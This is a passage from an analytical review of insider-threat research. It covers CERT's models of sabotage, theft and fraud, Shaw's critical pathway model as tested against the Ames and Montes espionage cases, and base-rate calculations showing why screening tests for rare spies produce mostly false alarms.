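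The model also fits partly because of how its terms are defined. Moore and colleagues define stressful events as those that cause concerning behaviour in people predisposed to malicious acts. A study using this definition can't test whether stressful events lead to concerning behaviour, because an event without that effect wouldn't count as stressful. Their list of unmet expectations includes low pay, lack of promotion and poor relations with colleagues, which many loyal employees could also report.

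At least one saboteur had a different motive. Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore (2008), in *Insider Threat Study*, a later report in the same series, describe a telecommunications employee who shut down the system that gave emergency services the addresses of callers so that he could restore it and impress his new supervisor. Band and colleagues, who discuss the same case, note that he was not disgruntled. Better access controls might have stopped him, but looking for angry employees would not have identified him.

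### Responses that help and responses that provoke

CERT's models are more useful for showing how a sensible response can backfire. The table combines the effects that its researchers describe.

| Employer's response | How it can reduce the risk | How it can increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The employee fears further punishment and stops | Resentment grows, or the employee hides the conduct better |
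| Overlooking violations | The employer avoids a confrontation and may gather evidence | The employee feels safe and goes further |
| Enforcing rules | Consistent enforcement keeps expectations realistic | Sudden enforcement takes away freedoms the employee is used to |
| Monitoring | The employer finds preparations for an attack | Excessive monitoring damages trust and morale |
| Counselling or other help | Disgruntlement falls without punishment | Poor-quality help leaves the problem in place |
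| Dismissal | The employee loses access | The employee gains a grievance and may still have a way in |

The case of a 20-year-old webmaster at a government facility shows how sanctions can escalate. His supervisor waited a month before formally raising his lateness, offensive comments and neglect of his work. After a manager threatened to dismiss him, he came in late seven more times and quarrelled with other staff. The facility then restricted him to one server and limited his remote access. After another dispute, his supervisor wrote a dismissal letter but did not deliver it. The webmaster broke into the supervisor's computer, found the letter and planted a logic bomb.

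The facility may have provoked him, and it left him enough access to retaliate. Earlier sanctions might have worked better, or might only have made him attack sooner.

The models support one practical rule for dismissals. Moore and colleagues advise employers to find and close every way an employee can get into the system before telling the employee about the dismissal. They warn that if an employer has lost track of its accounts, it may be too late to dismiss someone safely. Closing access first makes sense even if disgruntlement has little to do with the attack, because a former employee without access can do little damage.

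The evidence for supportive management is weaker. Moore and colleagues recommend regular reviews, clear job descriptions and employee assistance programmes, which offer counselling for personal or work problems. They acknowledge that they based this advice on expert opinion, because the case files rarely recorded whether such measures worked.

The cases also cannot show that sanctions usually fail. In 74 per cent of the cases where others had noticed concerning behaviour, the insider faced consequences for it and attacked anyway, but the study included only cases that ended in an attack. It therefore leaves out any employees whom a reprimand or counselling stopped from attacking. A fair test would follow employees with similar problems, some sanctioned and some given help, and count the later attacks in each group.

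Another case raises the question of how much blame the employee deserves. A database administrator at a government agency had a good record until she developed a depressive disorder. She complained to human resources that male colleagues were overriding her technical decisions, but nobody acted. Her supervisor later demoted her. She filed a discrimination complaint and took another job. When she learned she had lost the complaint, she logged in remotely and deleted critical data. It took 115 employees 1,800 hours to restore it.

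Band and colleagues treat her illness as a predisposition that produced a need for revenge. But the timing suggests at least as strongly that the failed complaint produced it. The agency had also ignored an earlier chance to deal with the conflict. She resigned, so a rule that covered only dismissed employees would not have applied to her.

### Saboteurs and spies compared

In 2006, Band and colleagues compared 30 sabotage cases with nine espionage cases. PERSEREC had chosen the nine because the spies had used information technology. The researchers built a model of each crime, then built a third model of what the two had in common and drew six observations from it.

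| Shared observation | Sabotage cases | Espionage cases |
|---|---|---|
| Personal predispositions contributed to the risk | All with data (60% of cases) | All 9 |
| Stressful events contributed | 29 of 30 | 6 of 9 |
| Concerning behaviour was present | 27 of 30 | All 9 |
| Technical actions could have alerted the employer | 27 of 28 | All with data |
| The employer ignored or missed rule violations | 23 of 27 | All 9 |
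| Weak access controls made the crime easier | 28 of 30 | All with data |

The last three observations mainly concern the employer's failings. They are useful for finding weak points, but they fit nearly every case, unsurprisingly, because anyone who steals secrets or wrecks a system must have got past the controls.

Stress is the weakest similarity. The three spies without a known stressful event were Ana Montes; Leandro Aragoncillo, who passed documents to officials in the Philippines; and a man named Hoffman, who sold proprietary information abroad. Band and colleagues suggest that the people or governments receiving the information may have had more influence on these three than on the other spies. That would fit the evidence on recruits and divided loyalties, but three cases are too few to establish it.

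Most of the sabotage was a single event, often after the insider had left, and the saboteur frequently used a hidden way into the system. The spies worked for longer and mostly used their own accounts to look at material they did not need for their jobs. Closing accounts on the day an insider leaves could therefore prevent some sabotage, but it would not stop an employee from spying before then.

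Money can also keep espionage going, because payment can increase a spy's need for more. Robert Hanssen counted on Soviet and Russian payments to relieve his debts, but the payments encouraged him to spend more, so he needed still more money. The sabotage cases do not show this pattern, and a single attack may satisfy a saboteur who wants revenge.

Band and colleagues thought sabotage and espionage were similar enough to call them "variations on the same aberrant behavior". They stress that they built the two models independently, but they had developed much of the sabotage model before the espionage group began, and CERT staff worked on both. To create the common model, they sometimes had to replace specific factors with more general ones. A saboteur's wish for revenge and a spy's wish for money can both count as "personal needs", but an employer would have to look for different signs of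 each.

The CERT modelers say that their models describe cases and do not predict them. They place the models in the middle of a scale from the system dynamics researcher Dennis Meadows, which runs from exact forecasts, such as when and where the next attack will occur, to purely philosophical exploration. The models can suggest, for example, whether a bank that checks new employees' backgrounds will lose less to fraud than it otherwise would have, but they cannot estimate how likely a particular employee is to attack.

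Even the middle level needs some knowledge of how strong the effects are, which the researchers list as still to be added. They conclude that sabotage and espionage share "critical predictors", which is more than this evidence supports. The model helps them organise hypotheses about causes, but they did not test it on employees whose later conduct was unknown.

### Theft of intellectual property

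CERT did not extend the common model to every insider crime. In *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property for Business Advantage* (2009), Moore, Cappelli and colleagues argue that a separate model for each of CERT's four types of crime is more informative than a single model, because the crimes develop differently and call for different countermeasures.

They studied 35 cases in which people took confidential information to help them in a new job, their own business or a foreign organisation, excluding people who sold it. Compared with the saboteurs, fewer of these thieves had technical jobs (55 per cent against 86 per cent), and more were still employed by the victim (65 per cent against 41 per cent). The cases fell into two groups of roughly equal size.

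Moore and colleagues call the people in one group entitled independents. They acted alone, usually taking material from their own area of work, and about half had helped to develop what they took. In 44 per cent of cases, they had signed an agreement about who owned such material. The researchers think many felt the work belonged to them. Being refused a pay rise or promotion could then lead them to look for another job and take the work with them. More than half stole within a month of resigning, and two thirds had authorised access to everything they took. Fewer than a quarter tried to deceive their employer during the theft.

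The other group involved an ambitious leader, who recruited insiders or directed them from outside. One department head at a securities firm had his staff collect documents, sent in resignations for all of them over a weekend, and started work with them at a competitor the following week. These thefts took more planning, and in 84 per cent of cases the planning began at least a month before the insider left. Leaders often needed material they had no permission to see, so they had to recruit others or obtain more access. Employers therefore had more opportunities to notice these thefts.

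Disgruntlement, which is important in the sabotage model, was much less common among these thieves. Moore and colleagues found expressed dissatisfaction in 39 per cent of the independent cases and 6 per cent of the leader cases. They found none in the nine cases where the theft was meant to benefit a foreign government or company. Those nine cases are the closest to espionage, and they are further evidence that people can betray an employer without being angry with it.

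The theft model also complicates the advice to treat employees kindly. Moore and colleagues describe an employee they considered a serious risk, who had been told that his work had saved the company millions of dollars. They believe the compliment strengthened his sense that he owned the work. Praise that might calm a resentful administrator could therefore encourage a designer to take a product to a competitor. This hypothesis is based on one case, and an employer could still praise the work while making clear who owns it.

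### Fraud

CERT defines fraud as stealing or changing information for financial gain. Its researchers found that fraudsters differed from saboteurs in their motives, characteristics and technical methods. Some had money problems and found it easy to commit fraud using the systems they worked with every day.

Kowalski and colleagues describe two cases that show why the sabotage model fits fraud poorly. In one, an employee who processed health insurance claims worked with people in organised crime, who submitted false claims. The scheme diverted nearly $20 million. The company did not require a second person to check the claims, so the employee could approve them without breaking into anything.

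In the other case, a payroll employee at a telecommunications firm moved to a new position, but the firm left her old access in place. An associate told her he needed contact details for a financial services business he was starting. She gave him confidential information on 1,500 employees, and he used it to commit more than 100 identity thefts.

Neither account mentions a grievance or a dismissal. Both crimes needed an outsider, who in the payroll case also came up with the idea. A second check on claims might have stopped the first fraud, and removing old access when an employee changed jobs might have stopped the second. An employer could take either precaution without judging anyone's mood or character.

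## The critical pathway model

CERT's researchers built separate models of sabotage, theft and fraud because the crimes develop differently. Eric Shaw, a clinical psychologist and former intelligence officer who worked with them, looked instead for what such crimes have in common. In his critical pathway model, a person brings vulnerabilities to a job, comes under stress and begins to behave in ways that worry other people. The employer then responds in a way that makes matters worse, and the path ends in a hostile act such as espionage, sabotage, a leak or a shooting.

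### From ten cases to a general model

Shaw wrote about computer specialists before he described a pathway. In *The Insider Threat to Information Systems*, Shaw, Ruby and Post (1998) describe a workplace that found it had hired two convicted hackers. In 2005 Shaw and Lynn Fischer of PERSEREC published a study of ten people who had attacked the computer systems of companies in critical infrastructure. As Band and colleagues summarise it, the study already contained the whole sequence, in which predispositions and stressors lead to troubled behaviour, and an attack follows when managers do too little or the wrong thing.

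Shaw and Sellers presented this as a general model in 2015. They applied it to Benedict Arnold, the American general who changed sides in 1780; Chelsea Manning, who gave secret documents to WikiLeaks in 2010; and Aaron Alexis, who attacked people at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013. All three fit, but Shaw and Sellers chose them as illustrations and knew how each case ended. In 2022 Shaw and Mark Lenzenweger, the psychologist who had analysed the Slammer test results, reviewed the model's strengths and weaknesses. Shaw (2023) gives the fullest account in *The Psychology of Insider Risk*.

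Shaw and Sellers took the name from business and medicine, where a critical path shows how the steps of a process depend on one another. For example, builders cannot put on a roof until the walls are up. The pathway to betrayal is closer to a checklist with a usual order, since Shaw accepts that an insider need not have all the predispositions and experiences he lists. Shaw and Sellers cite Weaver's unpublished analysis to say that the factors appear in "roughly" the order of their diagram, but they also list the order among the hypotheses that researchers could test.

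### The four elements

Predispositions are characteristics and experiences that a person brings to the job. Shaw includes medical or psychiatric disorders that affect judgement, problems with personality or social skills, a history of breaking rules, and contact with people whose interests conflict with the employer's. Employers can look for all of these in background checks. In the model, predispositions distort a person's judgement or make rule-breaking a familiar way of coping, so later stress does more damage.

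The category of risky contacts is broad enough to include the routine dealings of former diplomats and soldiers with foreign officials, and the connections of an employee's relatives. One of Shaw's examples is Baimadajie Angwang, a New York police officer born in China, whose parents belonged to the Communist Party. Prosecutors accused him of working for China but later dropped the charges. His case shows that family ties can bring someone under suspicion, but it isn't evidence that they lead to betrayal.

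A stressor is any event that demands adjustment, so a wedding or a promotion counts as well as a bereavement or a demotion. Employers may learn of stressors from personnel records, colleagues or the employee. Shaw drew his list of personal stressors from a scale by Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe. Scores on that scale correlate with susceptibility to illness, which is different from susceptibility to crime. Shaw also includes childhood events such as a parent's divorce, and he concedes that nobody knows whether recent stress matters more than old stress.

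According to Shaw, stress acting on a vulnerability "almost always" produces visible warning signs, which he calls concerning behaviours. These are breaches of rules or norms that colleagues or managers see or hear about, and they range from late timecards to hacking a supervisor's computer, as Robert Hanssen did. They differ from predispositions in timing, so an arrest for drunkenness is a predisposition if it happens the week before someone starts work and a concerning behaviour if it happens the week after.

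Shaw supports this part of the model with a PERSEREC study of 83 people from the Department of Defense who took sensitive data and were arrested between 1985 and 2017. In 32 of the cases (39 per cent), public sources showed that someone had noticed concerning or changed behaviour before the arrest. Shaw describes this as similar to the 80 per cent in CERT's research, but it is about half that. Some of the behaviour may also have followed the crime, because the researchers included behaviour up to the arrest. Public sources leave out a good deal, so the true figure is probably higher than 39 per cent, but the study does not support "almost always".

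The last element is how managers respond once concerning behaviour has brought an employee to their attention. Shaw describes four kinds of failure: managers do not recognise the risk, recognise it but do not investigate, investigate but do not act, or act in a way that increases it. Shaw and Sellers give the example of a chief information officer who lost his job for monitoring executives' messages. Several years later he hacked the company, and he blamed the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him.

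Once an attack has happened, almost anything the employer did beforehand looks like a mistake, since doing nothing counts as neglect and dismissing the employee can count as provocation. Researchers can also disagree about which mistake an employer made. Shaw writes that nobody who worked with Jeffrey Carney, the Air Force linguist who spied for East Germany, was aware of his depression or resentment. Herbig and Wiskoff write that his supervisors knew of his distress but left him in his job. A coder could record either account as a poor response by the employer.

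Shaw now adds a step he calls the crime script, which comes before the act. It covers planning, rehearsal, recruiting helpers and avoiding detection. Manning, for example, contacted two newspapers before sending the documents to WikiLeaks. These signs are more specific than lateness or a bad temper, but by the time they appear the person has usually decided to act.

### Vulnerability under stress

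The model's central idea comes from psychopathology, the study of mental disorders. In a diathesis-stress model, a person can carry a vulnerability (the diathesis) for years without harm and falls ill only under enough stress. The greater the vulnerability, the less stress it takes. Shaw and Sellers also compare their account with general strain theory, which explains juvenile crime in a similar way. The idea could explain why most people with a difficult character, and most people who go through a divorce, never betray anyone.

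Shaw and Sellers suggest giving an employee points in each category and comparing the total with those of known cases. Adding points does not quite match the theory, however. Let V stand for vulnerability and S for stress. A score that adds them is

R = V + S,

whereas a simple way to express the idea that vulnerability does harm only under stress is

R = V × S.

Suppose one employee has V = 8 and S = 0, and another has V = 4 and S = 4. Adding the numbers gives both employees a score of 8, while multiplying them gives the first a score of 0 and the second 16. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown which formula describes insiders better. The model's developers mostly add, and acknowledge that this is an assumption.

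### Ways off the path

Shaw draws the pathway as a triangle that narrows towards a hostile act, because far more people have the risk factors than ever commit one. Arrows leading out of the triangle represent people who leave the path. He groups 23 mitigating factors into self-care, social support, personal resources and enlightened management. They include staying in counselling, having a close friend to confide in, having savings, and having a manager who understands the problem, offers help and sets limits. Risk factors also count for less if they are minor or long past.

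The list comes from people who had many risk factors but did not seem to be moving towards an attack. Shaw gives no figures for how often offenders had the same advantages, though some clearly did. He says religious engagement protects against many risks, but Hanssen was a devout Catholic throughout his years of spying.

Finding a new job is also on the list, since it takes a person away from the source of a grievance. But many of the thieves in CERT's cases stole around the time they resigned, and most of the saboteurs had already left their jobs when they attacked. Leaving may well calm some people but give others an occasion to steal, so an employer would be unwise to assume that a resignation ends the risk.

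### Aldrich Ames, 1961–1985

*An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 1994) gives enough dates to compare Ames's life with the model.

| Element | Events |
|---|---|
| Predispositions | Father's serious alcohol dependency; failing grades at university (1960–61); took a delivery bicycle while drunk (November 1961) |
| Stressors | Damaging assessment of his work in Turkey (1972); separation from his first wife (October 1983); mounting debts (from December 1983); her divorce petition (September 1984) |
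| Concerning behaviours | Arrest for drunkenness (April 1962); drunken incidents at Christmas parties (1973 and 1974); secret papers left on a subway train (1976); drunken row and traffic accident in Mexico City (1981–83); girlfriend brought to CIA housing for officers under cover (autumn 1984) |
| Organisational responses | Verbal reprimand for the lost papers (1976); one counselling session, then a post in Soviet counterintelligence (1983); transfer approved but not carried out (after November 1984) |
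| Hostile act | Letter to the KGB (16 April 1985); payment of $50,000 (17 May); delivery of documents identifying more than ten sources (13 June) |

Ames's case has every element of the model, and the CIA's failures are the most striking. Its security office put notes about the Christmas parties in his file, but his supervisors apparently never heard of them. A manager in Mexico City recommended that Ames be assessed for alcohol abuse. He saw a counsellor once, denied having a problem and had normal blood tests. The medical office did not ask the security office what it knew. His next managers, who did not learn about his drinking either, put him in charge of a branch with access to every CIA operation involving Soviet intelligence officers.

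The order of events fits the model less well. Shaw treats four alcohol or driving incidents from 1961 to 1965 as predispositions, on the grounds that they happened before Ames joined the CIA. But the Senate committee found that Ames started full-time work there in February 1962, so only the bicycle incident came earlier. Under Shaw's rule, the other three are concerning behaviours, which means that worrying conduct began more than twenty years before the divorce and the debts.

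Ames worked for the CIA for 23 years before he betrayed it, and a career that long contains enough disappointments to put one before almost any incident. Finding an earlier stressor, such as the assessment in Turkey shortly before the first drunken Christmas party, therefore does little to support the sequence. His work also did not decline steadily. He earned his best ratings in New York between 1976 and 1981, and his supervisor called his performance excellent in the job he held when he approached the KGB.

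The last months before the crime fit the model better. In the separation agreement, Ames took on $33,350 of debt and promised his wife $12,600 in instalments, a total of $45,950. He told the committee's chairman that he first thought of espionage between December 1984 and February 1985, soon after the divorce proceedings began. But in the same interview he put his debts at $10,000 to $13,000 and said it "was not a truly desperate situation". The pressure seems to have come as much from how he saw his future with Rosario Casas, whom he planned to marry, as from the money he owed.

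The pathway explains little about June, when Ames did the greatest damage. He had expected $50,000 to solve most of his money problems, so by then the main stressor had eased. He still carried five to seven pounds of documents out of headquarters in plastic bags. Ames said the KGB had neither prompted him nor promised more money, but Victor Cherkashin said he drew the names out of him. The motives Ames gave all arose from his first act. He said that he had crossed a line he could not step back over, that he wanted to remove sources who might expose him, and that he saw the prospect of as much money as he could ever use.

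Ames's betrayals led to the deaths of at least ten sources, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Underlining a Monumental CIA Snafu*. Counterintelligence staff had recommended moving him to a less sensitive post because he intended to marry a foreigner, and the head of the clandestine service agreed, but there is no record that anyone acted on the decision. The transfer might have prevented many of the deaths, and the CIA could have carried it out without understanding his drinking, debts or character.

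### Ana Montes and the order of events

Montes is a harder test, because she was recruited, acted from conviction and took no salary. She came under suspicion in 1994, but investigators could not prove anything and did not discover her spying until late 1999, according to The Washington Times (2003). She pleaded guilty in 2002 and was sentenced to 25 years. She left prison in January 2023, according to a Reuters story carried by CubaBrief (2023).

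Shaw and Sellers, and later Shaw, match each element to something in her life. Her predispositions include treatment for anxiety and depression, and childhood summers in Puerto Rico, where her father argued for the island's independence. The stressor is her father's bullying of his children. One investigator thought she came to see American policy towards Nicaragua and Cuba as the same kind of bullying. At work she was aloof, and she reportedly walked out of an urgent Pentagon meeting during a crisis. The failure to catch her in 1994 could count as the poor organisational response.

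But Montes had agreed to help Cuba while she was a graduate student, before the Defense Intelligence Agency hired her. Her conduct at the agency and its response to her therefore cannot have contributed to that decision, and could only have helped someone catch her sooner. The one real chance to stop her was at hiring, when she left her psychiatric history off a background questionnaire and exaggerated her academic record. Even if she had disclosed that history, it would have revealed only a common condition and nothing about Cuba.

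Some of the evidence is also classified inconsistently. Shaw and Sellers put her travels under predispositions, while Shaw's book puts them under concerning behaviours. The book also counts her relationship with Cuban case officers as a concerning behaviour, and so as a warning sign of the insider act, although it defines contact with a hostile case officer as part of that act.

A simpler explanation is that Montes objected to American policy and a friend who already worked for Cuba asked her to help. Her father's treatment of her may explain her politics, but that explanation depends on one investigator's reading of her private writings, and many people with harsh fathers hold no such views. Shaw and Sellers suggest that Cuban intelligence may have recruited her during a student year in Madrid, but the case against her friend Marta Velazquez suggests that the recruitment happened in graduate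 school.

Shaw admits that he developed the framework from cases of people who grew increasingly disgruntled. He does not know whether it applies to "non-disgruntled insiders (should they exist)", such as people sent to penetrate an organisation. His doubt about whether they exist matters because, if opposition to a government's policies counts as disgruntlement, no ideological spy could be an exception. The model's developers also accept that some offenders may give little or no signal, and they have named Montes as an example. This concession is more convincing than the list of warning signs, since the model's categories fit Montes only in hindsight and its sequence does not fit her at all.

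### The fraud triangle and other accounts

The American criminologist Donald Cressey interviewed imprisoned embezzlers for *Other People's Money* (1953). He concluded that a trusted person steals when he has a money problem he feels unable to share, sees that he can secretly use his position to solve it, and can justify the theft to himself. Later writers named this the fraud triangle and labelled its sides pressure, opportunity and rationalisation.

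The triangle explains Ames's first approach to the KGB with fewer factors than the pathway, and it doesn't need to include his drinking. His debts were the pressure. The CIA had approved his meetings with Soviet officials, so he had an innocent reason to visit the embassy. His letter described two or three Soviets who had offered to work for the CIA, and he told himself that this was "essentially valueless information" because the agency believed that the KGB controlled them. Montes had no known money problem, so she fits the triangle less easily unless pressure includes the pull of a political cause.

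Shaw's four elements leave out opportunity, although it is the part an employer can control most directly. Herbig's five requirements for espionage include it. Because these requirements don't specify an order of events, they fit Ames and Montes equally well, but an employer cannot use them to tell when someone is becoming more dangerous.

Charney, the psychiatrist who interviewed Hanssen, divides a spy's life into ten stages, from early experiences through a crisis and recruitment to remorse, periods of inactivity, arrest and brooding in prison. His account continues after the first betrayal, where Shaw's stops. Ames said that in the weeks after the first payment it was "as if I were sleepwalking", which resembles the shock Charney expects once a spy realises what he has done. Montes fits Charney's account only if her reported guilt at not protecting her siblings from their father counts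 as the private sense of failure that he puts at the start.

### Revisions and present use

Shaw (2024) describes several changes to the model since the 2022 review. Stressors now include organisational upheavals, such as mergers and changes of leadership, and events that affect a whole community, such as the Covid pandemic. They also include social identity stress, a conflict between an employee's strongest beliefs and the employer's policies. Adding this stressor lets the model account for people who act from conviction, though not for someone like Montes, whose beliefs had turned her against the government before she worked for it.

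Shaw has added immaturity to the predispositions, citing Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard who spied for the Soviet Union, as an example of naivety. He warns that an employee in therapy may still be a risk, which weakens one of the mitigating factors. He also proposes that suicidal thoughts may be a "gateway" to betrayal for some of the many people who have them but do not kill themselves. He calls these revisions useful hypotheses and invites readers to send their own observations.

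Each addition lets the model describe more offenders, but it can also raise the scores of loyal employees. The pandemic put pressure on nearly everybody, so a point for living through it would not distinguish a future spy from a loyal colleague. Treating suicidal thoughts as a sign of disloyalty could do harm, because employees afraid of losing their clearances would have a reason to hide such thoughts.

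The model has nevertheless spread widely. Shaw reports that more than 2,000 practitioners have taken part in training. Analysts can score a case in about two hours with a program called Pathfinder, or in 20 minutes with a shorter index. Shaw says that different analysts reach similar Pathfinder scores and that the two tools agree closely. The scores could be consistent and still be inaccurate, because both tools rest on the same assumptions. In pilot testing, known offenders scored higher than ordinary employees, but this comparison does not test whether the stages occur in the order the model proposes.

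Other software searches employees' messages for unusual levels of anger, blame and a sense of victimisation, which together make up Shaw's measure of disgruntlement. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that two contractors, GDIT and Everfox, have announced a joint product that uses linguistic analysis to apply the pathway. Searching for resentment suits saboteurs, on whom the model was first based, but it would probably miss a contented thief or a careful ideologue.

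Sellers and Shaw also suggest that a risk score could help their own side's case officers judge whether a foreign official is open to recruitment. A case officer can make many wrong guesses, since each may waste only a few dinners, but a security officer who guesses wrong may end a loyal employee's career.

Shaw is more cautious about the pathway than some who promote it. *People*, in the trade magazine Security Magazine, says insiders follow a "rather predictable" path. Shaw and Sellers wrote that the science of determining security risks "remains in its infancy", and the model's developers accept that there is no single route to betrayal. Shaw, who heads the consultancy Insider Risk Group and has a commercial interest in the model, also points out that he has no control groups. He cannot say how many people with many risk factors never offend, or how many offenders have few. He set up a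 certification course with an exam partly to stop employers from labelling people based on one or two items.

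## How well the known factors predict betrayal

Shaw is not alone in having no control groups. Most research on insiders lacks them, which leaves it unclear what people mean when they say that debt, divorce or resentment "predicts" betrayal. They could be making any of these claims:

- The factor is common among known offenders.
- The factor is more common among offenders than among loyal colleagues with the same access.
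- An employer could use the factor to identify offenders before they act.

Case files can show that a factor is common among offenders. To show that it is more common among offenders than among their colleagues, researchers also need comparable records on the colleagues. To show that it predicts offending, they must record it before anyone knows who will offend, wait, and then count both the offenders they missed and the loyal people they suspected.

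| Factor | Known offenders | Loyal colleagues | Tested in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a man | 91% of recent spies | About 80% of people with access | No |
| Debt | 33% of spies | Unknown | No |
| Family or relationship upheaval | 27% of spies | Unknown | No |
| Trouble at work | 78% of insiders before first contact | Unknown | No |
| Concerning behaviour that others noticed | 39% of data thieves, 80% of saboteurs | Unknown | No |
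| Critical pathway score | Average of 51.7 in a pilot | Average of 14.8 in the same pilot | No |

Most of the evidence therefore supports only the claim that a factor is common among offenders. Research on resentment goes a little further. Shaw, in *Implications of the critical pathway to insider risk for current personnel security*, reports that his measure of disgruntlement, taken from people's messages, distinguishes merely unhappy employees from those who have shown signs of insider risk. This comparison is useful because it includes unhappy people who did nothing worse. But many of those who showed signs of risk may never have betrayed their employer.

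Even a factor that is much more common among offenders can be useless for finding them. Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, counted 1,485 identified spies on American soil between 1990 and 2019. The yearly chance of being one of them was about 1 in 13.1 million for people born in the United States and 1 in 2.2 million for people born abroad. The risk was about six times higher for people born abroad, but only a tiny fraction of them were identified as spies in any year. The ratio could be quite different among trusted employees, because Nowrasteh's figures cover the whole population and include many people who broke arms export laws, some by selling weapons to drug cartels.

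### The critical pathway pilot

In 2022 the developers of the critical pathway published early results from a study that did include loyal employees. They scored three groups on the model's risk factors. "Known good" employees averaged 14.8, people referred for investigation 27.0, and "known bad" cases from the archives 51.7.

The averages rise in the order the model implies, but they are weak evidence that it can predict anything. The developers do not report hiding the outcomes from the scorers, and a scorer who knows that a man sold secrets may treat an ordinary quarrel with his manager as a warning sign. A convicted spy's file also contains the results of a criminal investigation, while a loyal employee's may contain little more than annual reviews. The score mostly adds up recorded problems, so it will tend to be higher for people with thicker files.

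The score for referred employees has another problem. People are usually investigated because somebody has noticed worrying conduct, which also earns points. This group would therefore score higher than the "known good" employees even if everyone in it was innocent. An investigator needs to know whether the score separates the guilty from the innocent among people already under suspicion. The developers recognise this, and their ideal study would include people who came under suspicion and were then cleared.

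They also scored some individuals repeatedly as they moved towards an insider act, and the scores rose over time. But these people all went on to commit the act. Loyal employees' scores might also rise during a bad year and fall again later, and only a study that included loyal employees could show how often that happens.

The developers described the pilot as preliminary and promised a full report. Since then, Shaw has mainly presented evidence about how consistent the scores are, not how accurate. His 2024 article gives no results from studies that followed scored employees to see who later offended. The developers say the model still needs such studies, as well as norms for each organisation that uses it.

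### Twenty spies in a million

Suppose that this work succeeds and produces an excellent test. Its usefulness would still depend on how rare spies are. Let s be the share of spies whom the test flags, c the share of loyal employees whom it correctly clears, and p the base rate, here the share of employees who are spies at a given time. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who really are spies:

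PPV = (s × p) / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)).

Suppose that 20 of a million people with clearances are spies, and that a test flags 90 per cent of spies and clears 99 per cent of everyone else.

| | Spies | Loyal employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 10,000 | 10,018 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 989,980 | 989,982 |
| Total | 20 | 999,980 | 1,000,000 |

Only 18 of the 10,018 flagged people are spies, or about one in 557. The test wrongly flags just 1 per cent of loyal employees, but there are 50,000 loyal employees for every spy, so false alarms far outnumber correct ones.

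The figure of 20 per million is an assumption, but it is probably not too low. In Herbig's data, 37 people with clearances began offending between 1990 and 2015, or about 1.4 a year. If nine out of ten offenders are never discovered, about 14 begin each year. If each continues for five years, about 71 are active at any time, which is 18 per million if four million people hold clearances.

Even if the pilot's averages were accurate, they would not solve the problem. The developers did not report how widely scores varied within each group, but if the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, about two thirds of people would score within 10 points of their group's average. An employer that investigated everyone who scored above 40 would then flag 88 per cent of offenders and 0.6 per cent of loyal employees. With 20 spies in a million employees, about one in 330 flagged people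 would be a spy. If the standard deviation were 15, about one in 3,000 would be.

The same test works much better for common kinds of misconduct. If 5 per cent of employees falsify their expenses, and a test catches 90 per cent of them and clears 99 per cent of the others, 83 per cent of the people it flags will be guilty. An employer that has successfully predicted absence or petty theft therefore has no reason to expect similar success with espionage, which is much rarer.

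### A second test, and why it helps less than it should

One response is to require more than one warning sign. If the 10,018 flagged people take a second test of equal quality, and its errors are independent of the first test's, it will flag about 16 of the 18 spies and 100 of the 10,000 loyal employees. The positive predictive value rises from 0.18 per cent to about 14 per cent. A third such test would raise it to 94 per cent, but the three tests together would miss more than a quarter of the spies.

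This improvement requires the tests to be independent, meaning that a loyal employee who fails one is no more likely than any other loyal employee to fail the next. Real warning signs are seldom independent. After a divorce, a loyal employee may fall into debt, drink more, come to work late and quarrel with a supervisor, and an analyst might count five warning signs from one misfortune. The signs may also come from a single source, such as a manager who dislikes the employee and writes both the bad review and the report of a conflict.

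If 30 per cent of the loyal people who fail the first test also fail the second, instead of 1 per cent, 3,000 false alarms remain instead of 100. The positive predictive value then falls from 14 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

The critical pathway itself is a reason to expect this overlap. If stress produces concerning behaviour in vulnerable people, it will also do so in those who are loyal. So the more accurate Shaw's account of how one stage leads to another, the less an employer learns from each additional stage.

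Evidence of the betrayal itself is less likely to result from ordinary troubles. Nathan Laatsch, for example, emailed a foreign government to offer secrets. A divorce may make a loyal analyst late for work, but it will rarely lead him to do that. Such evidence can justify an investigation by itself, though it appears only once the person has decided to act.

### The National Academies and the polygraph

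In 2003 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a similar calculation in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*. A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while a person answers questions, and American agencies use it to screen employees. The committee imagined giving a fairly accurate polygraph test to 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. Examiners could set the test either to catch most spies or to accuse few innocent people.

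| Setting | Spies flagged | Loyal employees flagged | Spies as a share of those flagged | Share if 20 in a million are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Accuse few innocent people | 2 of 10 | 39 | 5% | 0.1% |

The last column applies the same error rates to the lower base rate used above. The committee assumed a base rate 50 times as high and still judged the choice between these two settings unacceptable for screening Department of Energy employees. Most of the research had studied polygraphs in investigations of specific incidents, and the committee thought they were probably less accurate in general screening.

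The calculation leaves out other effects a polygraph programme might have. Some people may confess during the examination or decide not to spy because they fear it. But a pass can also falsely reassure an employer. Aldrich Ames passed two CIA polygraph examinations while spying for Moscow.

### Estimates based on people who were caught

Researchers can estimate the share of spies a test would flag only from spies who were caught. The pathway's developers compare this problem to Berkson's bias, in which two illnesses may seem connected when researchers study only hospital patients, because either illness can put a person in hospital. Similarly, drinking and quarrelling at work may each draw an investigator's attention, so they will appear together more often among caught spies than among all spies. A test built on these cases would probably do worse against a careful spy who stays sober and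 gets on with colleagues. The assumed 90 per cent is therefore likely to be too high for the spies who are hardest to find.

### Screening every applicant

PERSEREC has studied whether the Department of Defense should use the model's predispositions to screen recruits. *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening to Prevent Insider Attacks* (Baweja, McGrath and colleagues, 2019) draws on a review of the unclassified research and interviews with nine specialists in psychological assessment. In the preface, PERSEREC's director, Eric Lang, calls the critical pathway "a descriptive framework rather than a predictive model".

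Baweja and colleagues think there is solid evidence that predispositions are related to insider attacks, but they expect the associations to be small on average, similar in size to the link between intelligence and how far people get in their careers. Despite that link, nobody could use an intelligence test to pick out the one person in 50,000 who will run a large company. The researchers conclude that testing all applicants would be premature.

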